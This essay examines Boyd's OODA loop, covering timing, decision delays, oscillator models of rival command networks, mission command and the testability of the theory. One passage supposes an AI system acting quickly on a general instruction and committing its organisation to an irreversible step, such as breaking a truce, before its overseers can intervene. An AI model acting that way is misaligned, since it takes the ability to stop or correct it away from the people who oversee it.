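In The Strategy Bridge's *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat*, Canadian officer Alastair Luft argues that timing matters as much as speed, since many battles would have ended differently if the fastest side always won. He takes the idea from martial arts. In boxing, a "one-two" is a jab with the leading hand followed by a cross with the other. If each punch is a beat, the half-beat is the instant after the jab lands and before the cross begins, when the boxer is easiest to catch off balance. Luft borrows two ways of setting up such a moment from the martial artist Bruce Lee. A fighter can move slowly until his opponent settles into that pace, then speed up. He can also start at a normal or quick pace and slow down for the final attack, so that the opponent commits himself and is out of position when the blow arrives.

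Suppose the attacker in the river example switched from the ford to the bridge within an hour. The defender would not yet have sent his reserve anywhere, so he would send it to the bridge. The attacker does better to wait until the reserve is well along the road to the ford. Luft argues more generally that a side that decides as fast as it can loses touch with what its opponent is doing.

Luft's modern case is weaker. In September 2019 drones attacked oil plants in Saudi Arabia and briefly halved the output of Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, shortly before it sold shares to the public. The shares sold for less than the Saudis had hoped. Saudi Arabia also stopped bombing Yemen during ceasefire talks with the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that claimed the attack. Luft suggests that the timing may have mattered more than the damage. But many things affect a share price, and we can't tell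 what the same attack would have achieved six months earlier.

Luft's objection is strong against the slogan that faster is better, but much weaker against Boyd, who used the same trick in his scheme for stopping a blitzkrieg, the fast armoured attack. The defenders thin out some sectors and retreat through them as bait. The attackers follow, bunch up or string themselves out, and the defenders' main force hits them from the side. The defenders win by letting the attackers rush forward, even though the attackers may be moving faster than anyone else on the field.

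Choosing the moment also has drawbacks that simply acting fast does not. The attacker has to see his opponent well enough to tell when he is off balance, and the opponent may recover while the attacker waits. Speed still helps, because a side that can act in two days can wait for a good moment that a side needing five would often miss.

### Opponents who win slowly

Some winners are slow throughout. Price describes an insurgent who works at a lower tempo than the army hunting him, keeps the initiative on his own timescale and is still there when the army goes home. He also cites the American manual on joint planning, which says commanders may sometimes gain by slowing down.

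William Lind, an American writer who helped bring maneuver warfare to the Marine Corps, makes a similar claim in a comment published with Kummer (2025), in *A few thoughts on “Speed versus Quickness”*. Lind calls the Taliban's loop in Afghanistan "almost geologic" and thinks they won "by stretching ours out to infinity", because the Americans needed to end the war and they did not. This resembles the second half of Boyd's aim, but Lind's explanation depends on endurance and has little to do with Boyd's chain of mismatches. Boyd's slower side fails because its picture of events is wrong. The Americans could have understood the Taliban perfectly and still gone home, because they were not willing to stay forever.

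Boyd credited guerrillas with a fast tempo. He and Lind can both be right, because a band that ambushes a convoy and vanishes within the hour is far quicker than the garrison that comes looking for it, while its leaders may be ready to fight for twenty years. Boyd said that in armies the cycle takes longer at higher levels of command, where there is more to consider. Anyone who claims that one side is faster therefore needs to specify the level and the period.

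The article that prompted Lind's comment raises the further difficulty that a side may be slow through its own doing. On 6 June 1944 the Germans were late in sending their tanks against the Allied landings in Normandy. Kummer blames Hitler's command arrangements, under which the generals had to ask his permission to move the tanks, and notes that Hitler heard of the landings only at about noon. He sees little evidence that Operation Fortitude, the Allied scheme to make the Germans expect the main landing elsewhere, changed German deployments in a meaningful way, though it usually gets much of the credit for the delay. Many historians would give Fortitude more credit than Kummer does, since strong German forces stayed near Calais for weeks after the landings, but his point about the first day is fair. To know how much one side slowed the other, we would have to know how slow the other would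 have been if left alone. Boyd was aware that armies can slow themselves down, and he wrote that complexity leaves commanders "captured by their own internal dynamics".

### Accidents, floods and disease

The argument assumes an opponent who forms a picture of events and acts on it, which a flooding river does not do. If hospital staff moved their patients in an irregular order and by unexpected routes, the water would rise just the same and the ambulance drivers would get lost. Secrecy would be worse still, since other hospitals need to know who is coming. Of Boyd's three terms, only quickness still helps, and it works differently. Each gain in speed against an enemy also makes his picture more out of date, whereas the hospital staff only have to finish before the water arrives. If they need six hours and have eight, going faster only gives them a wider margin.

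Disease is a partial exception, because bacteria can adapt to treatment by developing drug resistance. But nobody can make bacteria panic or turn them against one another, so the steps from confusion to collapse don't apply.

The chain still describes what happens in some disasters, with the responders as the slower side. A fire can spread faster than reports reach the commander, who then sends crews to streets it has already passed. After several such orders, the crews may stop believing him. Boyd's account can therefore explain how responders fail, but much of his advice on winning doesn't help them because they have no adversary to deceive or demoralise. They can shorten their own response time, and they can sometimes slow the hazard physically, with sandbags against floodwater or quarantine against disease.

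## When quicker decisions help and when they do harm

An army or a hospital can respond faster by getting news sooner, deliberating less, sending orders more directly or moving more quickly once the orders arrive. These changes have different drawbacks, and some kinds of haste make matters worse. Berndt Brehmer, a Swedish psychologist who studied military command, distinguished these ways of saving time in his *dynamic OODA loop* of 2005.

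### The delays Boyd left out

*Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control* (Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues, 2021) summarises Brehmer's objection that the original loop makes speed look like the aim, because it omits the commander's overall concept, the planning, the condition for stopping and the delays in the system. Brehmer added these, taking his terms for the delays from control engineering.

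| Delay | What it covers | For the convoy |
|---|---|---|
| Information delay | From an event until the people in charge know of it | Reports of where the families are take a day to reach the office |
| Decision time | From knowing until giving an order | The staff discuss which road to use |
| Dead time | From the order until someone starts to carry it out | Loading the trucks takes half a day |
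| Time constant | From the start of the action until it has its effect | The drive takes a day and a half |

If the staff need a day to decide, the whole response takes four days, and halving the decision time shortens it by only an eighth. Popular advice about the loop mostly concerns that one day. Armed forces have worked on the other delays too. HCSS's *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (2025), a policy note from a research institute in The Hague, links Boyd's ideas to the network-centric warfare of the 1990s, which combined shared information with precision weapons so that forces could learn and strike sooner.

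According to a paper from INSS, the strategic studies institute at the US National Defense University, people's beliefs and relationships change at their own rate, however fast a headquarters runs its decision cycle. A commander who wants a village to trust his soldiers may have to wait months to learn whether a decision worked, and making the next decision sooner won't shorten the wait.

In *Analysis of OODA Loop based on Adversarial for Complex Game Environments*, Lu, Ma and Wang (2022) add up the time each OODA stage takes and assume that the side with the smaller total wins. They do this before simulating a tank battle, so their simulation can't test that assumption.

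### How long to think

The aid agency's staff would choose a better road if they thought for longer, but the families would meanwhile have moved on. A simple formula, with hypothetical numbers, shows the trade-off:

expected loss = v(T + t) + c/t

Here the loss is measured in hundreds of families who get no food. T is the fixed lag, the three days of reporting, loading and driving, and t is the number of days the staff spend thinking. The situation changes at speed v. If v is 1, each day between the report and the convoy's arrival puts another hundred families out of reach. The difficulty of the judgement is c. If c is 4, a poor choice of road leaves 400 families unfed after one day's thought and 200 after two.

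The staff should stop thinking when another hour would add as much loss through delay as it would prevent through better judgement, which happens at t = √(c/v). With T = 3, c = 4 and v = 1, they should think for two days, and the loss is 7. If the fighting comes closer and the families hurry, so that v rises to 4, they should think for one day, but the loss rises to 20.

| Situation | v | T | c | Best t | Loss |
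|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families moving slowly | 1 | 3 days | 4 | 2 days | 7 |
| Families hurrying | 4 | 3 days | 4 | 1 day | 20 |
| Hurrying, and the staff surveyed the roads beforehand | 4 | 3 days | 1 | half a day | 16 |
| Hurrying, with reports by radio and loaded trucks close by | 4 | 1 day | 4 | 1 day | 12 |
| Hurrying, with both | 4 | 1 day | 1 | half a day | 8 |

So a faster-changing situation does call for quicker decisions, as Boyd's followers say, but deciding quickly recovers little of the extra loss. When the families began to hurry, the loss would have been 22 whether the staff had gone on thinking for two days or decided in half a day. Deciding in two hours would have raised it to about 60, because they would nearly have been guessing.

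Analysis before the event cuts c, and better sensing and transport cut T. In the table, the survey saves 4, the shorter lag saves 8, and doing both saves 12. The savings add up because the smallest possible loss is vT + 2√(cv), where T and c appear in separate terms. An agency with a fixed budget still has to choose how much to spend on each. The survey also speeds up the decision itself, since staff who already know the roads have less to work out.

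When an infection doubles every few days, each day of delay does more harm than the last, but the formula assumes that every day does the same harm. Staff who hear of an outbreak late should therefore spend less time deciding than staff who hear early, whereas in the formula T has no effect on the best t. The combined benefit of preparation and a shorter lag is also no longer exactly the sum of their separate benefits.

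The other assumption is that thinking longer always improves judgement. Nurses who are convinced that a new illness is influenza may gain nothing from two more days of discussion, because they need different information. Staff can sometimes get that information by acting. If the agency sends two trucks at once and holds back the rest, the drivers will find out which road is open, and a mistake will lose the agency two trucks' worth of food.

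Simpson and colleagues worry about AI making the thinking time very short. They argue that much military writing treats AI as a way to respond sooner, up to a point at which people can no longer follow the decisions. A system built for this may fail to recognise an unexpected event and go on recommending actions just as quickly. In the formula's terms, the machine has lowered c for familiar situations, but its users have cut t for every situation, including unfamiliar ones.

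Simpson and colleagues propose deliberately exposing a command system to small shocks so that its users learn from them, an idea they take from the writer Nassim Taleb. Their 2021 paper is an argument without experiments, so it offers little evidence of how often current AI systems would fail in this way.

### Strong reactions to old information

People can respond faster by noticing a change sooner or by correcting it more forcefully. Forceful correction does harm when their information is old.

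Suppose a hospital has been 100 boxes of masks short for some time, and its stock figures are always ten days out of date. Each day the buyer orders enough to replace what the staff use, plus a fifth of the latest reported shortage, and the boxes arrive at once. For ten days the figures show a shortage of 100 boxes, so she orders 20 extra boxes a day, and by day 10 the hospital has 100 too many. The figures then begin to improve, but they show a shortage until day 15, when the surplus reaches 150. She cuts her orders but keeps them low for too long, and around day 34 the hospital is more than 200 boxes short. Each swing is bigger than the one before, even though every order is a sensible response to the figures she has.

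If she had ordered a tenth of the shortage each day, the hospital would have had a surplus of 50 boxes on day 20, then a shortage of about 24, and the swings would have died away. The general rule comes from the equation

dx/dt = −k · x(t − τ)

where x is the gap between the actual and the desired state, k is the strength of the correction, and τ is the age of the information. The gap settles to zero only if kτ is below π/2, or about 1.57. With information ten days old, the buyer must correct less than about 0.157 of the gap per day. A tenth is within the limit and a fifth is beyond it.

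If the hospital's figures were five days old, the limit would double to about 0.31, and ordering a fifth of the shortage each day would be safe. So quicker sensing allows stronger action. Ordering more each day without fresher figures turns a shortage into alternating gluts and shortages. The defender at the river, who marches his reserve back and forth after each report, has much the same problem.

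The buyer could also solve the problem without newer figures. She knows what she has ordered in the past ten days, so she can subtract it from the reported shortage and order only the difference. This is a modest form of planning that requires a record of her own actions and a rough model of their effects. But it doesn't help with changes she didn't cause, such as a ward that suddenly doubles its use of masks.

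People don't seem to allow readily for delays in information. Brehmer and Robert Allard had volunteers fight simulated forest fires by sending crews to places on a map. When the crews' reports arrived late, the volunteers lost more forest, and they seldom adjusted by letting the crews decide more for themselves. The volunteers were amateurs, and an experienced fire chief might do better, but a late report looks much like a current one unless it is marked with the time.

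### Two command networks that try to stay ahead of each other

The equations so far describe one side facing a situation. Alexander Kalloniatis and Mathew Zuparic, of the Australian defence department's science organisation, have modelled two opposing sides whose members each repeat a decision cycle. They adapted the Kuramoto model, which physicists use to study how things with their own rhythms, such as flashing fireflies, synchronise.

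In *Fixed points and stability in the two-network frustrated Kuramoto model* (2015), they call the sides Blue and Red. Each Blue person i obeys this equation, and each Red person obeys a matching one:

dβᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + σ Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ sin(βⱼ − βᵢ) + ζ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ sin(ρⱼ + φ − βᵢ)

| Symbol | Name | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| β, ρ | Phase | How far round the decision cycle a Blue or a Red person has got |
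| ω | Natural frequency | How fast someone would go round if left alone |
| B, M | Networks | Which Blue people respond to each other, and which respond to which Red people |
| σ | Internal coupling | How strongly people adjust to colleagues on their own side |
| ζ | Cross-coupling | How strongly they adjust to their opponents |
| φ | Frustration | How far ahead of the opponent Blue tries to be |

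The left side of the equation is the speed at which the person moves round the cycle. The σ term pulls him towards his colleagues, speeding him up if they are ahead of him and slowing him down if they are behind. The ζ term pulls him towards a point φ ahead of his opponents. "Frustration" is the physics term for a pull towards a fixed gap.

In their main example, Blue is a hierarchy of 21 people: one leader, four subordinates and 16 people below them. Red is 21 people linked at random, a structure the later work compares to an insurgent group. Each of Blue's lowest 16 faces one Red person. Red's members are naturally slightly quicker, averaging 0.551 against Blue's 0.503, so Red would gradually lap Blue if the two sides ignored each other. Blue tries to get ahead of Red, while Red tries only to keep level.

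Blue succeeds even though its people are slower. Once the two sides lock together, they go round the OODA loop at the same speed, with Blue a constant distance ahead. In this model, being ahead of an opponent is different from being faster. Kalloniatis and Zuparic chose the equation so that a side gains nothing by repeatedly lapping the other.

Blue's lead is much smaller than the lead it seeks. The figures below follow from the equation for the two sides' average positions.

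| Lead Blue seeks (share of a full cycle) | Lead Blue gets |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4% |
| 25% | 11% |
| 41% | 16% |
| 47% | 8% |
| 47.5% | No steady lead |

Blue pulls towards its chosen lead and Red pulls equally hard towards no lead, which would leave Blue with half the lead it wanted. Red's natural speed reduces that a little. If Blue aims for nearly half a cycle, the two pulls almost cancel wherever the sides are in the cycle, and what is left cannot overcome Red's speed. Red then laps Blue repeatedly. Blue does best by aiming for 41 per cent of a cycle, which gives it a lead of about one sixth of a cycle.

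Their other main result is that a side can break up even when Blue and Red seek the same lead. As Kalloniatis and Zuparic gradually strengthen the ties between opponents, the Red people in contact with Blue stay in step with it, while the rest of Red drifts away from them and eventually loses all common rhythm. This looks like the collapse Boyd wanted to cause in an enemy, but it happens because Red's internal coupling is 0.5 against Blue's 8.

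Ahern, Zuparic and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling*, connected this model to the Lanchester equations, in which each army's losses depend on the number and effectiveness of its enemies. They multiplied each side's effectiveness by its internal agreement and by a factor that grows with its lead, up to a quarter of a cycle. The benefit of a lead is therefore an assumption of their model, but their results do show what a side gives up to get one.

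A side could lose by attending too closely to the enemy. In one run, each side reacted more strongly to the other as its own losses mounted. As Red tried to stay ahead of Blue, its members fell out of step with one another and its fighting power collapsed. Attending too closely to colleagues also did harm. When two identical forces each had most of their strength at the rear, a side with loose internal ties was slow to bring up its reserves, while a side with overly tight ties stayed coordinated but fell behind the enemy.

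The third case pits 50 linked Blue units against five separate Red units of the same total strength, with Red's entire force already at the front. Blue could win with slightly less effective weapons, but only within a small range of settings. Making Blue's transport up to 15 times faster did not sharply improve its results, and a big enough advantage in weapons outweighed good coordination. Ahern and colleagues also assumed that Red was unaware of the benefits of getting ahead in this case, which favours Blue.

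Wars usually involve more than two parties. In *Adversarial decision strategies in multiple network phased oscillators* (2020), Zuparic, Kalloniatis and two colleagues add a third network, Green. Blue uses its leaders to deal with Green and its more numerous junior members to deal with Red, and there are again conditions in which Blue stays ahead of Red. *Mathematical modelling of decision cycles in a competitive environment with neutral parties* (2022) also includes neutral groups, and criticises the earlier oscillator models for treating the timing of decisions separately from their purpose.

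Neither Kalloniatis and Zuparic nor Ahern and colleagues compare their results with records of a real operation. They drew the natural frequencies at random and chose the couplings by hand, and Ahern and colleagues call their 50-unit case fictitious. Storr's objection to the loop also applies to the equations, which always place each person at one point on a circle. The model omits orientation, since nobody in it is ever mistaken about the situation.

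The 2015 equation also leaves out the delays that Brehmer added. Each Blue person reacts to his Red opponent's current position, whereas a real commander works from reports that are hours or days old. With such a lag, Blue might not keep its steady lead, especially if cross-coupling is strong, which resembles the buyer's large orders for masks. Ahern and colleagues suggest that planners could use their method to weigh spending on weapons, transport and communications, but someone would first have to work out how to measure the coupling of an actual headquarters.

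## Shared intent in place of detailed orders

In the models of Kalloniatis and Zuparic, people on the same side stay coordinated by constantly adjusting to one another. Boyd thought a well-prepared force could stay coordinated with very few messages, because its members would interpret a situation similarly and know what their leader wanted. He developed this alternative to detailed planning in "Patterns of Conflict" and then devoted a separate briefing to it, "Organic Design for Command and Control".

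That briefing began as a complaint about the focus on equipment. In a 1989 lecture to Marine officers, which Brown and Osinga reproduce, Boyd recalled an hour-and-a-half Pentagon talk on command and control that covered only hardware and how it fitted together. He blamed the same attitude for the failure of Nifty Nugget, a 21-day exercise in 1978 in which American staffs practised sending reinforcements to Europe. Staffs who had never worked together were so busy following long procedures, he said, that they couldn't keep track of events outside. Officials wrote more elaborate procedures for the next exercise, Proud Spirit, and it collapsed even faster. Boyd's explanation is only partly fair. Brown's notes to the lecture also list the breakdown of a worldwide computer system and shortages of ammunition and transport aircraft, and the staffs would have been short of aircraft even if they had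 known one another well.

### Purpose, main effort and a common outlook

Decisions take longer at higher levels of command, so a force whose platoons all wait for orders from the top moves only as fast as its slowest headquarters. If each platoon does as it likes, the force loses cohesion. Boyd therefore wanted leaders to set the purpose and let the people on the spot decide how to achieve it. He took two ideas for doing this from the German army of the Second World War.

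Boyd described the mission as a contract. The subordinate agrees to serve his superior's purpose, and the superior agrees to let him choose how. Before agreeing, the subordinate may object that the task is impossible or that he lacks the resources. Boyd pointed out that a contract between two people doesn't coordinate a larger group, so for that he relied on the *Schwerpunkt*, or main effort. When everyone knows which unit has the main effort, the others can, without asking, give way to it on the roads, send it their spare ammunition and accept thin defences elsewhere.

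Both devices depend on people who think alike. "Without a common outlook," Boyd wrote, superiors cannot give subordinates freedom and still have their actions fit together. In the lecture he compared such people to a family, whose members need only a word or two to understand one another, while strangers would need a long explanation.

A leader who gives few orders still has to know what is going on. Boyd wanted one channel for orders going down and several independent ones for information coming up, because reports change as they pass from one level to the next. When he took charge of an air base in Thailand, he sent his legal officer and his comptroller around the base to talk to people. They took no notes and told him each evening what they had learned. His one strict rule was never to use any of it to punish anyone, because people would then stop talking. By the end of the briefing he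 had replaced the term "command and control" with "appreciation and leadership". By appreciation he meant seeing clearly what people are doing and what it is worth, without interfering.

### One operation under two kinds of order

Suppose a brigade must cut the road out of a town before dark, so that the enemy troops inside can't leave. A river lies between the brigade and the road, with a road bridge near the town and a railway bridge ten kilometres downstream. The brigade has two battalions, some guns, and aircraft that will attack the road from 11:00 to 11:30.

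Suppose the enemy blows up a road bridge at 05:50, just before a brigade is due to attack across it. Under a synchronised timetable, the staff have given every unit a place and an hour. The guns are to shell the far bank at 06:00, the first battalion is to cross the bridge at 06:20, the second is to follow at 07:00, and the first is to reach the road at noon, after the aircraft have gone. Under an order that states intent, the brigade commander has told everyone that the enemy must not leave by the road tonight, that the first battalion has the main effort, and that the rest should help it.

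| Time | Under the timetable | Under the order that states intent |
|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | The guns shell the far bank on schedule, though nobody can cross | The first battalion's commander asks the guns to save their shells and sends scouts to the railway bridge |
| 07:00 | The second battalion arrives on schedule and blocks the road behind the first | The first battalion leaves for the railway bridge, and the second pretends to prepare a crossing near the town |
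| 11:00 | Aircraft attack the road while the staff rewrite the timetable | Aircraft attack the road just as the first battalion reaches it |
| 14:00 | The first battalion leaves for the railway bridge | The first battalion holds the road, but it is out of range of the guns, and its ammunition trucks are still beside the broken bridge |
| 18:00 | The first battalion reaches the road at dusk, after many of the enemy have left | The first battalion is running out of ammunition |

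The timetable fails first, because each step depends on the one before and only the staff know how the steps fit together. The order that states intent fails later and for a different reason. The first battalion's commander solved his own problem well, but his move conflicted with arrangements that other people had made, and his battalion came under air attack. He could have prevented the attack with a radio call at 10:00. Under the timetable, his men would have been safe from it without a call.

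A staff that expected to lose the road bridge could have written the railway bridge into the timetable as an alternative and saved most of the day. Losing a bridge is easy to foresee. Shared intent is more useful when something happens that nobody planned for.

### From a briefing to Marine Corps doctrine

Boyd's ideas reached the Marines through a few officers and a Senate aide. According to Cowan's *Warfighting Brought to You by*, Michael Wyly, who had commanded a platoon in Vietnam, became head of tactics at the Marines' Amphibious Warfare School in 1979. His superior, Bernard Trainor, told him to design a course on the fringes of existing doctrine. Boyd and William Lind, then an aide to Senator Gary Hart, helped him. *The Brain of the Marine Corps* adds that captains in the 2nd Marine Division persuaded its commander, Alfred Gray, to try the ideas in exercises. Gray had attended Boyd's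 briefing "Patterns of Conflict", according to the Marine Corps Association's *General Alfred M. Gray, Jr*.

Gray became Commandant, the head of the Marine Corps, in 1987. On 6 March 1989 he signed *Warfighting*, a short manual that made maneuver warfare official doctrine. *Reviewing “A New Conception of War”*, published by the watchdog group POGO, names Captain John Schmitt as the manual's principal author. Kerg's *Let Boyd Speak!* describes the manual as the result of a movement that had grown inside the Corps over the previous decade. Boyd supplied much of the theory, but the change also depended on Marines who already wanted it and a general with the power to order it.

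The U.S. Marine Corps manual *FMFM 1* corresponds closely to Boyd's slides in its sections on mission tactics, commander's intent and focus of effort. It divides a mission into a task and its purpose. If events make the task pointless, the Marine should still pursue the purpose. In the example, the task was to cross the road bridge and the purpose was to keep the enemy in the town.

In a talk within weeks of the manual's signing, Boyd called it the best one available and told his audience to start rewriting it at once, because the French had kept their drill regulations of 1791 for forty years and suffered for it. He also thought it relied too much on Clausewitz and should recommend focus instead of concentration. The Marines published a revised edition in 1997, a few months after he died.

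Many armies now teach something similar as *mission command*. The US Army's 2019 manual on the subject lists seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, a clear commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and acceptance of risk. In mission orders, commanders specify the result to achieve and leave the method to their subordinates. Disciplined initiative means that subordinates act without new instructions when their existing ones no longer fit, but only in pursuit of the commander's intent.

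### What the system costs to set up

A commander can write a good statement of intent in ten minutes, but most of the principles on that list take years to put in place. Günther Blumentritt, the German general from whom Boyd took the notion of a common outlook, assumed officers who had received "exactly the same training during the long years of peace". Teams also have to stay together. In his lecture, Boyd said armies should move people between posts in groups, but personnel offices preferred to move individuals because it gave them more flexibility. He also complained that American commanders used to leave war games to their staffs and play golf, so commanders and staffs would not know what the other could do when a real war started.

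Superiors also have to put up with mistakes. If the first battalion's commander loses his post because his trucks went to the wrong bridge, every other commander in the brigade will ask permission next time. Boyd told a story to show that people ask for written orders when they don't trust each other. A general once pressed him, in front of a witness, to do something Boyd thought dishonest. Boyd agreed to obey if he could have the order in writing, and promised to send copies to the whole command. The general sat down to discuss alternatives.

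All of this happens before the fighting starts, so a force without detailed plans still has to prepare. Both systems take months of combined work. A staff can prepare a timetable in days or weeks, but it serves only one operation. Shared training serves many operations, including some that nobody has imagined, but money can't speed it up much, and the benefit fades as people leave. A brigade assembled last month would probably do better with detailed orders, even if its commander favors Boyd's ideas.

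People who think alike can also make the same mistakes. The nurses who mistook a new illness for influenza had a common outlook, which contributed to their error. Boyd wanted people with different skills to face a wide range of situations together, which should make shared mistakes less likely. But this doesn't fit easily with the identical training Blumentritt described, and Boyd never worked out how alike people have to be.

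### Artillery, air space and supply

In the early 1990s Marines argued over whether initiative could coexist with *synchronisation*, the US Army's term for arranging activities in time and space so that their effects combine at the decisive point. According to Hammond, Boyd had worried about the Army's interest in it. Lind wrote in October 1993 that everything that followed from synchronisation was incompatible with maneuver warfare. The Marine Corps Association's *If Not Synchronization, What?* went further and recommended deliberately unsynchronised operations, with each unit acting when its own opportunity came.

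The example also shows the case for detailed coordination, since two battalions can't drive over a railway bridge at once and aircraft can't tell from a statement of intent which vehicles to spare. In *Fighting in the Real World* (Marine Corps Association, March 1994), McKenzie, a Marine officer, defended synchronisation as a tool for carrying out maneuver warfare. A reply, *Out of Sync with Maneuver Warfare* (Marine Corps Association), conceded that nobody on Lind's side denied the need to coordinate and prepare, but argued that the Army's term meant much more than that. McKenzie answered in *They Shoot Synchronizers, Don’t They?* that his critics were demanding an unnecessary choice between two extremes.

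McKenzie seems right about that. Boyd's own answer, the main effort, determines which unit gets a scarce resource. If the brigade has one portable bridge, it goes to the first battalion. But the main effort doesn't determine when aircraft should attack a road that friendly troops may have reached early, so someone has to fix a time or send a message. Boyd saw similar limits in the German attacks of 1918, where small units broke through but the army as a whole failed, partly because supply and communications could not keep up.

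Boyd praised Ray Smith, a Marine officer whose companies moved around Grenada as they pleased during the American invasion of 1983 while Army units were stuck. In a note on the same passage, Brown writes that the American forces had serious trouble coordinating with one another, which helped bring about the 1986 law that reorganised the Defense Department. The Marines' freedom may well have confused the enemy, but it did not help the services talk to each other.

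It makes sense, then, to fix times only for whatever two units can't safely use at once. But every fixed time is one a battalion commander has to wait for or hurry to meet, and a staff that enjoys making schedules will find reasons to add more.

### Armies that profess it and do not practise it

US Army doctrine in the 1980s listed both initiative and synchronisation among its principles. Holm (2021), in *An Alternate Portrait of Ruin*, finds many of Boyd's core concepts in that doctrine but concludes that the Army did not adopt his view of how to win. According to the Marine Corps Association's *Misunderstanding Synchronization*, in practice commanders and staffs often rushed to fill in a matrix of units and times, based it on an unrealistic picture of the enemy, and treated the finished matrix as the goal.

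The complaint has outlived that doctrine. The Strategy Bridge's *The Myth of Mission Command* argues that American and NATO manuals are still thick and detailed because the forces that produce them have a top-down culture. In 2008 its author suggested to the Army's chief of staff that a manual should be about thirty double-spaced pages, mostly short historical examples. This is one critic's opinion, without a survey behind it, so it doesn't tell us how common the problem is. But generals do have reasons to keep control, since they answer for their subordinates' mistakes and modern communications let them watch closely enough to step in.

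Supporters of mission command can rightly reply that the theory hasn't failed if nobody has followed it. But for anyone deciding whether to adopt it, the difficulty of getting large organisations to follow it is one of its drawbacks, and perhaps the largest.

### When local action commits everyone

Someone who acts quickly on his own judgement can also commit his whole organisation. In September 1931 officers of the Japanese army in Manchuria blew up a stretch of railway, blamed Chinese soldiers and began to seize the region. The government in Tokyo wanted to limit the fighting, but within a year it had accepted the conquest. The officers broke the kind of contract Boyd described, because they knowingly defied their government.

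An officer who thinks he is keeping the contract is a harder case. Suppose the railway bridge in the example is inside a zone that both armies have promised to stay out of during peace talks. The first battalion's commander knows only that the enemy must not leave the town, so he crosses at 09:00. The truce is over by the time the brigade commander finds out. The faster the battalion moves, the less chance anyone has to stop it, and the same would be true of an AI system acting on a general instruction.

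Boyd's contract offers some protection, because it lets subordinates object. In June 1999 Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, wanted troops to block the runway at Pristina airport in Kosovo, where Russian soldiers had arrived first. Mike Jackson, the British general on the spot, refused to risk a fight with Russia, and his government supported him. But this protection works only when the subordinate sees the danger. When only the leaders can see it, they have to forbid certain actions beforehand and keep irreversible decisions for themselves. Those decisions will be slow, and the prohibitions won't cover dangers the leaders haven't thought of.

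## Whether the theory can be tested, and what the record of war shows

Many armies that teach Boyd's ideas still issue detailed orders, so a victory by one of them is weak evidence that the ideas are right. More fundamentally, historians cannot test whether the side with the quicker loop usually wins unless they know how long each side's loop was, and Boyd did not explain how to time one.

### Timing a loop

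Suppose enemy infantry cross a river at night in a sector that one battalion defends. The first boat sets out at 01:00. A sentry sees the boats at 01:40, and his report reaches the battalion's headquarters at 02:30. The commander orders a counter-attack at 03:15. His tanks reach the river at 06:30, and an hour later he learns that the counter-attack has failed. A historian could time the commander's loop in at least four ways.

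| Clock starts when | Clock stops when | Length of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| The report reaches headquarters | The commander gives his order | 45 minutes |
| The sentry sees the boats | The commander gives his order | 1 hour 35 minutes |
| The first boat sets out | The tanks reach the river | 5 hours 30 minutes |
| The first boat sets out | The commander learns the result | 6 hours 30 minutes |

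If the enemy needs two hours to change his own plan, he is slower than the defender by the first two measures and much faster by the others. The choice of which military unit to time matters as much as the choice of measure. The sentry may have fired back within seconds, while the division behind him might not move for a day. Boyd gave no rule for deciding which level's cycle determines the outcome of a battle.

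Critics call the theory vague because a loop has no agreed start, end or unit, so two careful historians could time the same battle and disagree about who was faster. Few records give the times anyway. Writers therefore tend to infer from one side's collapse that the other must have been inside its loop. Argued this way, the claim that the faster side wins cannot be disproved, because the winner is always assumed to have been faster.

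William Lind came close to stating a version of the theory that evidence could disprove. In a March 1980 article, reprinted by Marine Corps University in a book on Boyd and the Marines, he wrote that the likely winner is the side whose cycle is "consistently quicker", including the time it takes to pass from one cycle to the next. He argued that the slower side's reactions miss by a growing margin until it realises that it can't control events. A historian could look for that growing margin in dated orders and reports. Lind's examples of this kind of war were Genghis Khan's campaigns, the German blitzkrieg and almost all Israeli campaigns, but someone would have to time the cycles on both sides before using them as evidence.

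Boyd's followers have also suggested signs of being inside an opponent's loop that do not depend on speed. One contributor to Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* holds that nobody is inside the loop until the opponent's orientation is distorting what he observes, a condition called incestuous amplification. Commoncog's *Much Ado About The OODA Loop*, an essay for business readers, gives as its sign an enemy who turns inward and whose departments begin to argue. A historian could look for either sign before knowing who won, but neither shows who caused the trouble. The contributor to Slightly East of New grants that incestuous amplification can be self-inflicted, and departments also argue in organisations that have no enemy.

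In air combat the steps of the loop may be too quick for anyone to see. Jim Storr, who denied that there is a loop, found almost no trace of repeated cycles in the biographies of ace fighter pilots. Beakley, in *Boyd, Aerial Combat and the OODA Loop*, replies from his own experience of combat flying that observation and action are almost simultaneous in a dogfight, and that it doesn't matter if nobody can make out the steps between them. It does matter for testing the theory. Beakley's better point is that a pilot brings most of his orientation with him from years of practice and needs only to see the enemy to complete it. If so, the fight depends largely on earlier training, and we would learn little from timing the fight.

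### A theory or a guide to thought

James Hasik, an American defence analyst, raised several of these problems in a December 2012 talk to Boyd's admirers on "problems of logic and evidence" in Boyd's work. He published his criticisms the following year as *Beyond the Briefing*. According to Shipman, in *Boyd and Beyond Local DC Event*, Hasik objected to the borrowings from physics and asked whether a loop that fits a dogfight also fits a large campaign. He also asked how original the loop was, given that quality engineers already had a similar cycle, plan-do-check-act, and whether Boyd's work should be judged as social science, history or war studies.

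The last question matters most because different readers would apply different standards. A social scientist would want predictions and a fair sample of wars. A historian would want an accurate account of each war, based on documents. An instructor at a staff college might only want the briefing to improve how officers think.

Roger Spiller, the Army historian whose critique Boyd annotated, thought Boyd's influence in the Pentagon gave him a duty to be "scrupulously accurate and complete". Boyd had told Spiller that the loop was only a starting point and that he hadn't picked the cases to fit it. Spiller replied that Boyd did not say so firmly enough to avoid misleading his audience. In the margin, Boyd objected that Spiller had himself been inaccurate about the loop's origin. The objection was fair, but it did not answer Spiller's demand that Boyd be accurate and complete.

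Most defenders now use the instructor's standard. Commoncog grants that the loop "is not backed by research" as a model of decision making, and treats it as a common-sense description from which Boyd went on to more interesting ideas. The same essay explains the vagueness by arguing that advice about trenches is useless once armies have tanks, so a theorist who wants to be useful for a century has to write in general terms and leave readers to apply them.

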